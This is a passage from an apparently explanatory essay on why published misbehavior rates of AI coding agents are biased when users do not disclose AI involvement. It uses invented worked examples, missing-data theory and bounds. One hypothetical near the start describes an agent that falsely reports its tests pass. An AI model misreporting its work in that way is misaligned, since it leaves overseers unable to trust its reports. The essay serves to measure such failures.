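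Requests, a widely used Python library, allows contributors to use language models, but they "must remove any LLM co-author tags and take full ownership of every line". Contributors who do both produce undisclosed work that a human has checked. Projects that require disclosure only for substantial AI use also leave less failure-prone work undisclosed, if small changes fail less often than large ones. The policy of the game engine Godot, for example, presumes that anything under 15 lines is trivial.

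This argument rests on how people use the tools rather than on a measured comparison of misbehavior rates, and it depends on whether a study examines commits or sessions. Suppose an agent falsely reports that its tests pass, and an expert notices, repairs the code, and commits it without disclosing the agent's involvement. A study of commits would see only the clean code, so it would find less misbehavior in undisclosed work. A study of sessions would still count the false report, and might find that experts' agents misbehave no less often than other people's.

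Undisclosed activity is almost certainly a mixture of all these cases. The following invented numbers describe another possible composition of the 40,000 undisclosed actions in the running example:

| Reason for the missing label | Actions | Misbehavior rate | Misbehaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool default or squashed commits | 30,000 | 1% | 300 |
| Expert reviewed the work and committed it by hand | 8,000 | 0.25% | 20 |
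| Contributor evaded a ban | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| All undisclosed actions | 40,000 | 1.3% | 520 |

In this example, the worst-behaved deployments, those evading bans, do conceal AI involvement. Their agents misbehave in 10% of actions, compared with 1% in disclosed work. Yet q0, the misbehavior rate across all undisclosed work, is only 1.3%, because these deployments account for a twentieth of that work. Their agents would have to misbehave in 84% of actions for q0 to reach the original 5%. The published rate can therefore be nearly right even if the worst deployers conceal their use of AI.

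### Labels before the outcome and reports after it

A bot account or a default signature is in place before anyone knows how the work will turn out. If the label doesn't change the agent's behavior, it can be related to misbehavior only through something that influences both, such as the deployer's skill or the difficulty of the task. Writing U for all such factors,

P(D = 1 | Y, U) = P(D = 1 | U)

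If the records contained U, the data would be missing at random (MAR), and an analyst could correct the published rate by reweighting. Records sometimes include the task type, but they almost never include the deployer's skill or motives.

When reports are made after the outcome is known, the outcome can directly affect whether anyone makes one. People post about an agent because it deleted their files, and companies publish incident reports, or are legally required to file them, because something went wrong. Even with complete information about deployers and tasks, the unreported cases would therefore not be missing at random (MAR).

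Commit signatures can belong to either type, since a developer can inspect the agent's work and then edit the message. Suppose a default setting signs 60% of the 100,000 actions regardless of outcome. The misbehavior rate is then 2.6% among both signed and unsigned actions, and the signed ones include 1,560 misbehaviors. If developers notice 960 of these and remove the signatures, the disclosed rate falls to 1.0% and the undisclosed rate rises to 4.9%. These rates are almost exactly those in the running example, and developers only have to edit the messages for fewer than 1% of all actions to produce them.

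If reviewers examine disclosed work more closely, as Spec Kit's maintainers intend, they will find more of its faults, and it will look worse than undisclosed work of the same quality.

### Mandates with penalties

A disclosure mandate makes deployers weigh the loss they expect from a label against the penalty for concealment. Let L be that loss, F the penalty, and p the chance of getting caught. A deployer who considers only these factors conceals if L is greater than pF. Deno's policy keeps L low and raises F, because maintainers reject pull requests that they suspect of undisclosed AI use. Ghostty also requires disclosure, but its public list makes L larger for people whose work is bad, so they are the most likely to keep concealing their AI use.

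Such a mandate can raise the disclosure rate without improving the statistics. In the original running example, suppose that 30,000 of the 40,000 undisclosed actions come from careful deployers whose agents misbehave 1% of the time, and that a new mandate persuades all of them to disclose:

| | Before the mandate | After the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rate (π) | 60% | 90% |
| Disclosed rate (q1) | 1% | 1% |
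| Undisclosed rate (q0) | 5% | 17% |
| True rate (q) | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The undisclosed rate more than triples even though no agent behaves differently. The published rate is as wrong as before, but it looks more trustworthy because the disclosure rate is much higher.

A mandate could also lead some deployers who now disclose AI involvement to conceal it, if disclosure brings new penalties. Rules against autonomous agents may unintentionally have the same effect. Under the policy of DSPy, a toolkit for building AI programs, agents must not open pull requests and must have their users submit the work instead. When an agent complies, its work is submitted from a human's account, which removes one of the most reliable signs of AI involvement.

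Audits can counteract false reporting when the auditor can establish the truth. In the US Medicare Advantage program, the government pays private insurers more for sicker patients, and some insurers exaggerate diagnoses. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $50 billion in resulting overpayments and describes proposals to check a limited number of records and penalize false ones, so that honest reporting becomes the better choice. An auditor can compare a diagnosis with the patient's condition, but a maintainer who suspects that an agent wrote an unsigned commit can usually judge only by its style. Under a rule like Deno's, a contributor who disguises agent work well escapes the penalty, and a human whose code looks generated may be penalized.

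## How concealment distorts rates, trends and rankings

A study that reports the disclosed rate q1 as if it were the true rate q makes an error of q1 − q. Substituting q = π q1 + (1 − π) q0 gives

q1 − q = −(1 − π)(q0 − q1)

Using the disclosed misbehavior rate (q1) to estimate the overall rate produces an error equal to the undisclosed share of activity (1 − π) multiplied by the difference between the disclosed and undisclosed rates (q1 − q0). The error is negative when undisclosed work has the higher rate. In the running example (π = 0.6, q1 = 1%, q0 = 5%), it is 0.4 × (1 − 5), or −1.6 percentage points.

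### How large the error can be

Dividing the true rate by the published one gives a multiplier, q/q1 = π + (1 − π)(q0/q1), which depends only on the disclosure rate and on how much worse undisclosed work is:

| Disclosure rate (π) | q0/q1 = 0.5 | q0/q1 = 1 | q0/q1 = 2 | q0/q1 = 5 | q0/q1 = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 1 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
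| 10% | 0.55 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

In the bottom row, a published rate of 1% could correspond to a true rate from 0.55% to 9.1%. A high disclosure rate helps, but it isn't enough by itself to make the published rate accurate. If deployers disclose 90% of their agents' work and the misbehavior rate is ten times as high in the rest, the published rate is as far off as it would be if they disclosed 10% and the misbehavior rate were twice as high in the rest.

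π is rarely known exactly, but it is for one project in computer-checked mathematics. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) reports that language-model sessions generated all 2,778 commits in its repository. Only 788 of them (28.4%) name an agent as the account or co-author. If the unmarked commits contained faults twice as often as the marked ones, the true fault rate would be 1.7 times the rate among marked commits. If they contained faults five times as often, it would be 3.9 times that rate. The two groups may well differ, because some sessions committed under human accounts early in the project. A fault rate based on the marked commits would therefore underrepresent the early work.

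### 60,000 records worth 99

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the same error into three factors. Let f be the share of the population that the analyst observes, which here is π. Let ρ be the correlation, across all agent actions, between disclosure (D) and misbehavior (Y), and let σ be the standard deviation of Y, which is √(q(1 − q)). Then

q1 − q = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

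The disclosed rate q1 is the average of D × Y divided by the average of D, so q1 − q equals the covariance of D and Y divided by f. That covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f leaves the three factors, ρ × σ × √((1 − f)/f). The identity requires no assumption about why deployers disclose, but it does require the recorded outcomes to be correct.

In the running example, σ is 0.159 and √(0.4/0.6) is 0.816, so

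ρ = −0.016 / (0.816 × 0.159) ≈ −0.12

The correlation of −0.12 looks weak partly because misbehavior is rare in this example. Even if deployers concealed all 2,600 misbehaviors, ρ would only reach −0.20.

Meng converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate on average. A random sample of n actions has an average squared error of about σ²/n. Setting this equal to 0.016² gives n = 0.0253/0.000256, or about 99. The 60,000 disclosed records therefore estimate the true rate no better than about 99 randomly chosen actions would. Two or three actions in a random sample of that size would typically be misbehavior.

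The standard 95% confidence interval around the published rate would run from 0.92% to 1.08%. It would shrink to between 0.997% and 1.003% with 60 million disclosed actions out of 100 million, but the effective sample size would still be about 99. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes us more confident in a misleading estimate.

Much smaller correlations can also greatly reduce accuracy. Using a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, an estimate based on responses from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, is as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400.

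Meng could calculate ρ because the election revealed the true vote shares, but disclosed records alone aren't enough to calculate it, since D equals 1 in all of them.

### Vaccine surveys and the official count

Three US surveys of vaccine uptake from the first half of 2021 could later be checked in a similar way, against official counts of first doses. People chose whether to answer the surveys, much as deployers choose whether to disclose AI involvement. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared a survey of Facebook users (about 250,000 responses a week), a Census Bureau survey (about 75,000 every two weeks), and an Axios–Ipsos panel (about 1,000 per wave).

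By May, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points and the Census survey by 14. The Axios–Ipsos panel, which recruited its members from a random sample of postal addresses, was off by about 4 points, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's effective sample size in April was below 10.

The trends and rankings were also wrong. The errors of the two large surveys were only a few points in January and later grew, so both surveys exaggerated the speed of the vaccination campaign. Bradley and colleagues also compared each survey's ranking of states with the official one, using a measure that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The Facebook survey scored 0.31 in March and 0.78 by May, while the Census survey scored 0.26 in March and 0.74 by May.

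The Facebook survey's operators had already objected to a draft of this analysis. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) argue that they designed the survey to detect changes and that its error could grow even if people's willingness to respond stayed the same. Their example is a population of two equal groups, one half as likely as the other to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to respond. The survey result is then always 1.2 times the true rate, so a true rate of 15% gives a result of 18%, and a true rate of 60% gives 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12, but both rates quadruple, so the survey measures the relative change exactly.

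They also point out that the states were hard to rank in March because their vaccination rates were close together. In their simulations, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to match the survey's ranking, far more than the survey's effective sample size for the national rate. This is a fair defense of the survey for some purposes, but not for estimating the national rate.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also suggest that some respondents may have falsely reported being vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues' correlation would then reflect both false answers and selective response. Studies of agents have the same problem when a language model is used to classify actions as misbehavior, because classification errors also contribute to the gap between the published and true rates.

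### False trends

Published rates can fall without any improvement in how agents behave. Suppose that of 100,000 agent actions, 80,000 come from careful deployers whose agents misbehave 1% of the time, and 20,000 from careless deployers whose agents misbehave 9% of the time. That makes 800 + 1,800 = 2,600 misbehaviors, or 2.6%. Careful deployers disclose 60,000 of their actions throughout, and only the careless ones change their habits:

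| Careless actions disclosed | Disclosure rate (π) | Published rate (q1) | True rate (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 | 80% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| None | 60% | 1.0% | 2.6% |

If careless deployers go from disclosing half of their actions to disclosing none, the published rate falls by more than half. An observer might attribute the drop to a new model or a safety campaign. If a new rule then made careless deployers disclose everything, the published rate would triple, and the rule would appear to have made agents misbehave more.

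Concealment can also make a rising misbehavior rate appear to fall. If the careless deployers stopped disclosing AI involvement just as their agents' misbehavior rate rose to 18%, the true overall rate would rise from 2.6% to 4.4% while the published rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%.

The trend in the coding agent Aider's activity depends on which signature one counts. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, commits with Aider's prefix in the message peaked at 36,439 in January 2025 and had tapered off by mid-2025. Commits with its suffix on the author's name were almost constant, at 195,029 in the October 2025 snapshot and 196,132 in the April 2026 snapshot. Only some of Aider's users have the prefix, so a misbehavior rate based on it could change simply because those users changed.

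Gaps in an archive can also produce false trends. In April 2026, agent and human commits in the same data both dropped by about half, which Khosravani and Mockus attribute to incomplete data for that month. Comparing agent commits with human commits exposes gaps that affect all commits, but it would not reveal a change in how often developers remove signatures.

### False rankings

An agent that always signs its work can look worse than one that rarely does, even if it is better with every kind of user. Let agents A and B each carry out 100,000 actions, with 80,000 for careful deployers and 20,000 for careless ones:

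| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior rate with careful deployers | 1% | 1.5% |
| Misbehavior rate with careless deployers | 9% | 15% |
| Signed actions | All 100,000 | 10,000, all from careful deployers |
| Published rate | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| True rate | 2.6% | 4.2% |

Counts distort the comparison even more. Agent A has 2,600 visible misbehaviors and agent B has 150, a ratio of 17 to 1 in the wrong direction. A ranking by counts can be wrong even if disclosure is unrelated to misbehavior, because an agent that signs ten times as often will have about ten times as many visible misbehaviors. This is one reason to be wary of Claude Code's lead in the Georgia Tech vulnerability tracker. A ranking by rates is more robust because it goes wrong only if disclosure is related to misbehavior, and more strongly for one agent than for another.

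Concealment is less likely to overturn a ranking when the published gap is large. In the data of Khosravani and Mockus, projects reverted, or undid, 0.17% of Aider's commits, 1.1% of Claude Code's and 1.38% of OpenHands's. Reverts are a rough sign of faulty work. Suppose OpenHands, which commits from its own bot account, signs everything, but half of Claude Code's commits are unsigned. Claude Code would then have the higher true rate if projects reverted more than 1.66% of its unsigned commits, which is only 1.5 times the rate for its signed ones. If half of Aider's commits were unsigned, projects would have to revert more than 2.03% of them, 12 times the signed rate, for Aider's true rate to exceed Claude Code's published rate. Concealment could therefore explain Claude Code's lead over OpenHands much more easily than Aider's lead over Claude Code.

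Factors other than concealment could also explain these differences. Human revert rates in the projects that use these agents range from 0.90% to 1.6%, so the projects differ. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents, cautions that users choose both the agent and the task, so differences between agents reflect both code quality and the type of work. The study also includes only 459 pull requests by Claude Code, whose signed work appears mostly in commits.

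Undisclosed agent work in the "human" group also distorts rankings of agents against humans. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) expects this to make the two groups look more alike, while *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) calls the direction of the bias uncertain. The groups look more alike if undisclosed agent work resembles disclosed agent work, but the comparison can reverse if it does not.

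Suppose humans make the same kind of error in 0.8% of 360,000 actions, and a study counts the running example's 40,000 undisclosed agent actions as human. The "human" group then contains 2,880 human errors and 2,000 agent errors, for an error rate of about 1.2% across 400,000 actions. The rate for disclosed agent actions is 1%, so agents appear slightly more reliable than humans, although their true error rate is more than three times that of humans.

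### When trends and rankings survive

Published rates can be badly wrong and still show the right trend or ranking if selection works the same way in each period or for each agent. Let s1 be the probability that a deployer discloses an action that was misbehavior, and s0 the probability for any other action. Then

q1/(1 − q1) = (s1/s0) × q/(1 − q)

In the running example, s1 is 23% and s0 is 61%, so the odds of misbehavior among disclosed actions are 0.38 times the true odds. If the true rate doubled to 5.2% and these disclosure probabilities stayed the same, the published rate would also double, from 1.0% to 2.0%, but would still be far too low.

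For the same reason, two agents with the same ratio s1/s0 keep their true order even if their disclosure rates differ. If one agent's users disclosed both kinds of action half as often as another's, its published rate would be unaffected. The correlation ρ is a poor guide to whether selection has stayed the same, because it also depends on how common misbehavior is. When the true rate doubles in the running example, ρ goes from −0.12 to −0.17 even though deployers disclose each kind of action as often as before.

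The ratio s1/s0 can change even if no deployer's habits do, for example when many careless new deployers arrive. If careless deployers disclose nothing, as in the earlier case, and their share of the 100,000 actions grows from 20% to 40%, the true rate rises from 2.6% to 4.2%. The published rate stays at 1.0% because every disclosed action still comes from a careful deployer.

Selection is more likely to stay constant over a short period. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, compared the Facebook survey's errors for different quantities. For the level of vaccination in the US, the median error was 12.8 percentage points and the median effective sample size was 15. For the change from one week to the next, the median error was 0.7 points and the effective sample size was 10,113. The survey was also more accurate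 for the difference between women and men than for the overall rate, though it put that gap at about 5 points when it was about 7.

Small weekly errors in the same direction add up. An overestimate of 0.7 points a week comes to nine or ten points over the study's 14 weeks, about as much as the survey's error grew. The survey could therefore measure weekly changes fairly well and still exaggerate the rise over several months, as Bradley and colleagues found.

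Comparing different datasets over time is riskier. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys against a vaccination benchmark for people aged 18 to 59. Seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 underestimated vaccination, whereas at least 23 of the 26 later ones overestimated it. Comparing an early survey with a later one would therefore probably have exaggerated the increase. Comparing agent studies that use different signatures or log collections could produce the same kind of error.

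Comparing agents within the same project removes the effect of differences between projects, including their disclosure rules, which can change the result. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* compared Devin's code with human code in many ways. Across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses found that later commits changed Devin's code sooner when lines of code were treated as independent. None found a difference within repositories. Comparisons within a project don't correct for developers who remove signatures from faulty commits, since that can happen in any project.

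If the gap between two agents' published rates is large enough, it can show which agent has the higher true rate, even when selection differs between them. Suppose the disclosure rate is at least 10% for each agent, and the misbehavior rate in undisclosed work is between one and five times the rate in disclosed work. The multiplier q/q1 then lies between 1 and 4.6 for each agent. If one agent's published rate is more than 4.6 times the other's, its true rate must also be higher.

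## Why disclosed cases cannot reveal the undisclosed rate

The last comparison between agents assumed that misbehavior is one to five times as common in undisclosed work as in disclosed work. An analyst with only disclosed records must base such an assumption on other information, because the records can look the same whatever the undisclosed rate is.

### Two worlds with identical records

Suppose that agents carry out 100,000 actions and users disclose 60,000 of them, including 600 misbehaviors. Both of these worlds are possible:

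| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed actions | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Misbehaviors among them | 600 | 600 |
| Undisclosed actions | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Misbehaviors among them | 400 | 2,000 |
| Undisclosed rate (q0) | 1% | 5% |
| True rate (q) | 1% | 2.6% |

Suppose World B, the running example, and a second world have identical disclosed records, down to the projects, dates and code, but different misbehavior rates among undisclosed cases. Any calculation on the disclosed records, from a significance test to a neural network that predicts misbehavior, gives the same output in both worlds, so it can't show which one is real.

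More records of this kind would not reveal q0, the misbehavior rate among undisclosed actions. Every additional million actions would add 600,000 known outcomes and 400,000 missing ones, so even unlimited data would only establish that π is 60% and q1 is 1%. According to Molinari, reducing this kind of uncertainty requires a different and better type of data, such as data with fewer missing outcomes.

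Medical researchers have the same difficulty with treatments, since they cannot observe what would have happened to a patient who took a drug if that patient had not taken it. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) builds on this analogy to work out which assumptions would identify the missing quantity.

### Two ways of writing the same model

A statistical model of disclosure describes misbehavior (Y) and disclosure (D) together. There are two common ways to split that joint distribution into factors. The pattern-mixture form, which Roderick Little developed in 1993, describes disclosed and undisclosed actions separately:

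P(Y, D) = P(D) × P(Y | D)

The three unknowns are π, q1 and q0. The disclosed records and the total number of actions determine π and q1 but leave q0 untestable. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, a study of HIV in rural Malawi, favor this form because it shows which terms the data determine.

The selection form starts with all actions and then describes which ones users disclose:

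P(Y, D) = P(Y) × P(D | Y)

The unknowns are now the true rate q and the two disclosure probabilities, s1 for misbehaviors and s0 for other actions. The data supply only two equations:

q × s1 = 0.006

(1 − q) × s0 = 0.594

Two different worlds fit the same disclosed data. In World A, the misbehavior rate (q) is 1%, and users disclose 60% of misbehaviors (s1) and 60% of other cases (s0). In World B, q = 2.6%, s1 = 23% and s0 = 61%. Because all three unknowns differ between the worlds, the untestable part is harder to spot. An analyst who assumes that s1 equals s0 seems only to be describing users' habits, but with these data that assumption also sets q to 1%.

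The textbook section *Nonignorable missing data* gives a medical example of a selection model. In the example, a study records 65% of people whose systolic blood pressure is 100 and everyone whose pressure is 200. Nobody could calculate the 65% from the recorded readings alone, because they would also need to know how many people with low pressure went unrecorded.

The selection form is easier to use for analysts who have views on why users disclose, and the pattern-mixture form is easier for those who have views on how undisclosed agents behave. But for these records, assuming that users disclose misbehaviors 0.38 times as often as other actions is the same as assuming that the undisclosed misbehavior rate is five times the disclosed rate.

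### What a good fit can show

An analyst might build a model in which users hide their agents' failures, find that it fits the data well, and take the fit as evidence of hiding. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, argue that this inference fails. For any model in which data are missing not at random (MNAR), they construct one in which data are missing at random (MAR) and which fits the observed data exactly as well:

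1. Fit the MNAR model. In the running example this might give q = 2.6%, s1 = 23% and s0 = 61%.
2. Rewrite it in pattern-mixture form, which gives π = 60%, q1 = 1% and q0 = 5%.
3. Keep π and q1, which the data determine, and replace q0 with the value that MAR implies. With no recorded characteristics to adjust for, that value is q1, or 1%.

The result is world A. It predicts the same 600 disclosed misbehaviors as the original model, so no measure of fit can favor either.

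The third step needs care because the general 2008 recipe does not always produce a MAR model, as Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*. That recipe takes the replacement from the original model's overall distribution, which here would set q0 to 2.6%. Since q1 is 1%, disclosure would still depend on misbehavior. Taking the replacement from the disclosed cases avoids the problem in this example. When outcomes have finitely many possible values, as with yes or no, some MAR model always reproduces the observed data, though it may imply a different true rate than the original model does.

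Molenberghs and colleagues use a survey taken a month before Slovenia's 1990 vote on independence to show how much equally good models can disagree. Many respondents answered "don't know" when asked whether they favored independence or would vote. Across nine models of these missing answers, estimates of the share of people who would turn out and vote yes ranged from 74% to 89%. Four of the nine reproduced the observed answers perfectly but filled in the missing ones very differently. The missing-at-random (MAR) counterparts of those four all gave 89.2%, and the actual result was 88.5%.

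Molenberghs and colleagues conclude that missing at random (MAR) is a sensible assumption for a main analysis. But we know MAR was nearly right only because of the vote, since the survey's fit could not have shown it. And MAR's success in one opinion poll is weak evidence that people who conceal agents' work resemble people who disclose it.

Some versions of MAR can be tested when the incomplete cases contain other information. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) gives examples with two yes-or-no variables in which the model has only seven parameters. That is too few to match every possible set of observed data, so some data would contradict the model. Jiang and Ding use the fact that HIV infection is permanent, so a negative test shows that any earlier missing result would also have been negative. In their invented example, the assumption that certain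 results are missing at random implies that at least half the population is infected. Later negative tests show that at most three-eighths of the people with those missing results were infected, so the assumption is false. Both tests use partial information about the incomplete cases, but disclosed records contain no information about undisclosed actions.

### Reweighting when data are missing at random

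If an analyst can defend MAR, the disclosed cases can be used to estimate the undisclosed rate. In the earlier example, careful deployers' agents misbehave in 1% of actions and careless deployers' agents in 9%. MAR holds there if the records show the deployer type for every action, disclosed or not, and disclosure is unrelated to misbehavior within each type.

| | Careful deployers | Careless deployers |
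|---|---|---|
| All actions | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Disclosed actions | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Probability of disclosure | 75% | 50% |
| Weight of each disclosed action | 1.33 | 2 |
| Disclosed misbehaviors | 600 | 900 |
| Weighted misbehaviors | 800 | 1,800 |

The published rate is 1,500 out of 70,000, or 2.1%. Inverse-probability weighting counts each disclosed action as 1 divided by its probability of disclosure, so that it also represents similar actions that nobody disclosed. The weighted total is 2,600 misbehaviors in 100,000 actions, which recovers the true rate of 2.6%. With X for the recorded characteristics, the general formula is

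q = E[ D × Y / P(D = 1 | X) ]

where E is the average over all agent actions. Undisclosed actions contribute zero to the sum because D is 0, so the formula never uses their unknown outcomes.

The method also requires positivity, meaning that P(D = 1 | X) is above zero for every kind of action that occurs. If careless deployers disclose nothing, they leave no records to weight. The 60,000 careful actions still give a rate of 1%, but the careless rate could be 1%, 9% or 50% without changing any record. Knowing exactly how many careless actions took place wouldn't show how many of them were misbehavior.

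Rare disclosure causes a milder problem. If careless deployers disclosed 20 of their 20,000 actions, each disclosed action would have a weight of 1,000. The estimated misbehavior rate would be 1.8% if one of the 20 were misbehavior and 3.8% if three were. A larger sample with the same disclosure probabilities would fix this, but it would not help with deployers who never disclose.

Cursor is rarely identifiable in commit data. Khosravani and Mockus found no commits by Cursor, despite its many pull requests. Horikawa and colleagues, using a different search and later data, found 1,160 Cursor commits, but in only 27 of 1,226 repositories. Those few repositories are a poor basis for representing all Cursor users, and giving more weight to Claude Code's commits would not make up for the missing data unless the two agents fail equally often.

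### Characteristics that could make the assumption plausible

Adjusting for deployer type is harder with real records than in an invented example, because real records contain only rough substitutes for it. The most obvious substitute is the tool, since its default setting largely determines whether a label appears. The tool's version also matters, because defaults can change between releases. Horikawa and colleagues note that Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, changed its default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. Two developers with the same habits could therefore leave different records because only one had updated the editor.

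An analyst would want to know the task and the size of the change as well as the tool, because people use the same tool for different jobs. Devin's pull requests, for example, contain more new features than bug fixes, while the reverse is true of its commits. Knowing the repository accounts for a project's disclosure rules and some of the difficulty of its code. The age of the contributor's account might be a rough proxy for experience, but long-standing contributors can be careless and newcomers can be experts.

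If all of these were recorded, the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption would be fairly plausible for labels that a tool applies before anyone sees the result, but not where developers remove labels from failures. Manski considers MAR "rarely credible" for data that researchers collect by passive observation, and GitHub signatures are such data.

Recording why a label is missing would help more than adding more facts about the project. Jiang and Ding divided missing HIV results by reason, treating people who had moved away as missing at random but not people who refused to answer. The loss of a label is probably less related to a fault when a maintainer squashed the commits than when the author deleted the label. An analyst could then treat labels lost through squashing as missing at random and leave the deleted labels as an open question.

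Adjusting for more characteristics can also undermine positivity. In the mathematics project described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE*, for example, early sessions committed their work under human accounts. If analysts suspected that the early work had more faults, they would want to adjust for the date. The marked early commits, if any exist, would then have to represent nearly all the work from that period.

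### When the total is also unknown

Both worlds at the start of this section contained 100,000 agent actions. For most agent activity nobody knows the total, so a third world is possible, with the same 60,000 disclosed actions but 540,000 undisclosed ones. In that world π is 10%, and if agents misbehave in 5% of the undisclosed actions, the true rate is 4.6%.

The missing total also prevents reweighting, which requires the probability of disclosure, π. This is the share of agent commits that are disclosed, and it can't be calculated because GitHub doesn't record which unlabeled commits agents wrote. Horikawa and colleagues' data from June 2025 to August 2026 contain 169,761 commits with an agent's signature and 2,654,096 that they label "Human". π would be 86% if agents wrote 1% of the "Human" commits and 39% if they wrote 10%. Matching commits on repository, date and size, which GitHub does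 record, doesn't remove this uncertainty because it also applies within each repository, month and size range.

Researchers sometimes assume a value for π without discussing it. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched commit author and co-author names, found 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 repositories, and labeled all other commits "non-agent", which, taken literally, means that π is 100%.

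The mathematics project is a rare exception because we know that language models generated every commit. Knowing this determines π. It also makes MAR unnecessary, since anyone with access to the repository can check the 1,990 unmarked commits for faults and measure q0 directly.

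## Bounds on the true misbehavior rate

Usually nobody can check undisclosed actions the way an outsider could check the mathematics project's unmarked commits. The disclosed records still rule out some values of the true rate, and each further assumption rules out more. The remaining values lie between two bounds, the lowest and highest true rates that fit the data and the assumptions.

### Bounds without assumptions

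Charles Manski derived the basic bounds in a 1989 article. Molinari recounts his example of a researcher who wants to know how many homeless people have a home six months later but can find only some of them again. Anywhere from none to all of the missing people could have homes by then.

Undisclosed agent actions can be treated in the same way. Their misbehavior rate, q0, must lie between 0 and 1. Putting those two extremes into q = π q1 + (1 − π) q0 gives

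π q1 ≤ q ≤ π q1 + (1 − π)

In the running example, the lower bound is 0.6 × 1% = 0.6%, the rate if the 600 disclosed misbehaviors are the only ones. The upper bound is 0.6% + 40% = 40.6%, the rate if all 40,000 undisclosed actions are misbehavior too.

The range is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of activity is undisclosed. Molinari proves that these bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the data, so a better calculation could not narrow the range. Users would have to disclose 99% of their agents' actions to reduce it to one point. In the mathematics project, only 28.4% of the commits name an agent, so bounds based on those commits alone would be 71.6 points apart.

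Because misbehavior is rare, the published rate of 1% is close to the lower bound. Few people would believe the upper bound, but public counts of faults can lower it where they exist.

### Narrowing the range with assumptions

Suppose first that agents misbehave at least as often in undisclosed work as in disclosed work (q0 ≥ q1). The true rate is then at least q1, and the range becomes 1% to 40.6%. Many readers probably make this assumption without noticing when they call a published rate a minimum. The assumption is false if most undisclosed work comes from careful experts. If all undisclosed work came from such experts, and their agents misbehaved in 0.25% of actions, the true rate would be 0.7%.

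This assumption leaves the upper bound where it was. To lower that, an analyst has to limit how bad undisclosed work can be, for example by assuming that q0 is at most k times q1:

q ≤ q1 × (π + (1 − π)k)

With k = 10, the upper bound falls from 40.6% to 4.6%. Each further unit of k adds 0.4 points, and at k = 100 the bound is back at 40.6%. The disclosed records contain no information about k. Ten would be too low if, say, a fifth of undisclosed actions came from deployers whose agents misbehave 60% of the time, since q0 would then be at least 12% even if everyone else's agents behaved perfectly. The best evidence for a value of k would come from projects where someone has checked both marked and unmarked work. (Analysts can also limit the odds of disclosure instead of the ratio of the two rates.)

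A second source of data can narrow the bounds if it measures the same thing. Suppose another platform has the same true rate, but its users disclose 95% of activity, and 2% of that disclosed activity is misbehavior. Without further assumptions, its bounds are 1.9% and 6.9%. The shared true rate must lie within both platforms' bounds. The second platform's range falls entirely within the first's range of 0.6% to 40.6%, so the shared rate must be between 1.9% and 6.9%.

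The narrowest of several ranges may have no effect on their intersection. Manski gives an example of three clinicians whose patients are assumed to have the same chance of survival. The ranges for that chance are 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%, which intersect at 50–60%. The intersection would be the same without the first range, even though it is the narrowest.

The assumption that two platforms have the same true rate is strong, because they may attract different users and tasks. The data can sometimes refute it. An analyst might also assume that undisclosed work on the first platform was no worse than disclosed work. That platform's range would then be 0.6% to 1%, which doesn't overlap with 1.9% to 6.9%, so at least one of the two assumptions would have to be wrong.

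| Assumptions | Lowest true rate | Highest true rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 40.6% |
| q0 is at least q1 | 1% | 40.6% |
| q0 is between q1 and 10 times q1 | 1% | 4.6% |
| The same, and the second platform has the same true rate | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| The same, and the limits on q0 also hold on the second platform | 2.0% | 2.9% |

The invented true rate of 2.6% falls within the bounds in every row, but only because the assumptions hold in this example. If they were false, the bounds in the last row would be just as narrow but could exclude the true rate.

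### Sorting missing cases by reason

Jiang and Ding also narrowed their bounds on the HIV infection rate by sorting the missing results by reason. Their data came from a survey in Malawi that followed 4,062 people. Among those still alive, the share without a result rose from 29.2% in 2004 to 42.0% in 2008. Most of these people had moved or were temporarily away, or the survey had lost their results. For this group, Jiang and Ding treated results as missing at random among people of the same sex and region. They assumed nothing about the results of the rest, who had refused, were in hospital, or were missing for other reasons. This second group made up 8% to 12% of the sample each year.

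The same method works for agents. Let r be the share of actions that lost their label for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and u the share that lack one for any other reason, so that π + r + u = 1. If the first group misbehaves at the same rate as agents overall, an analyst can set it aside and apply the worst-case bounds to the rest:

π q1 / (1 − r) ≤ q ≤ (π q1 + u) / (1 − r)

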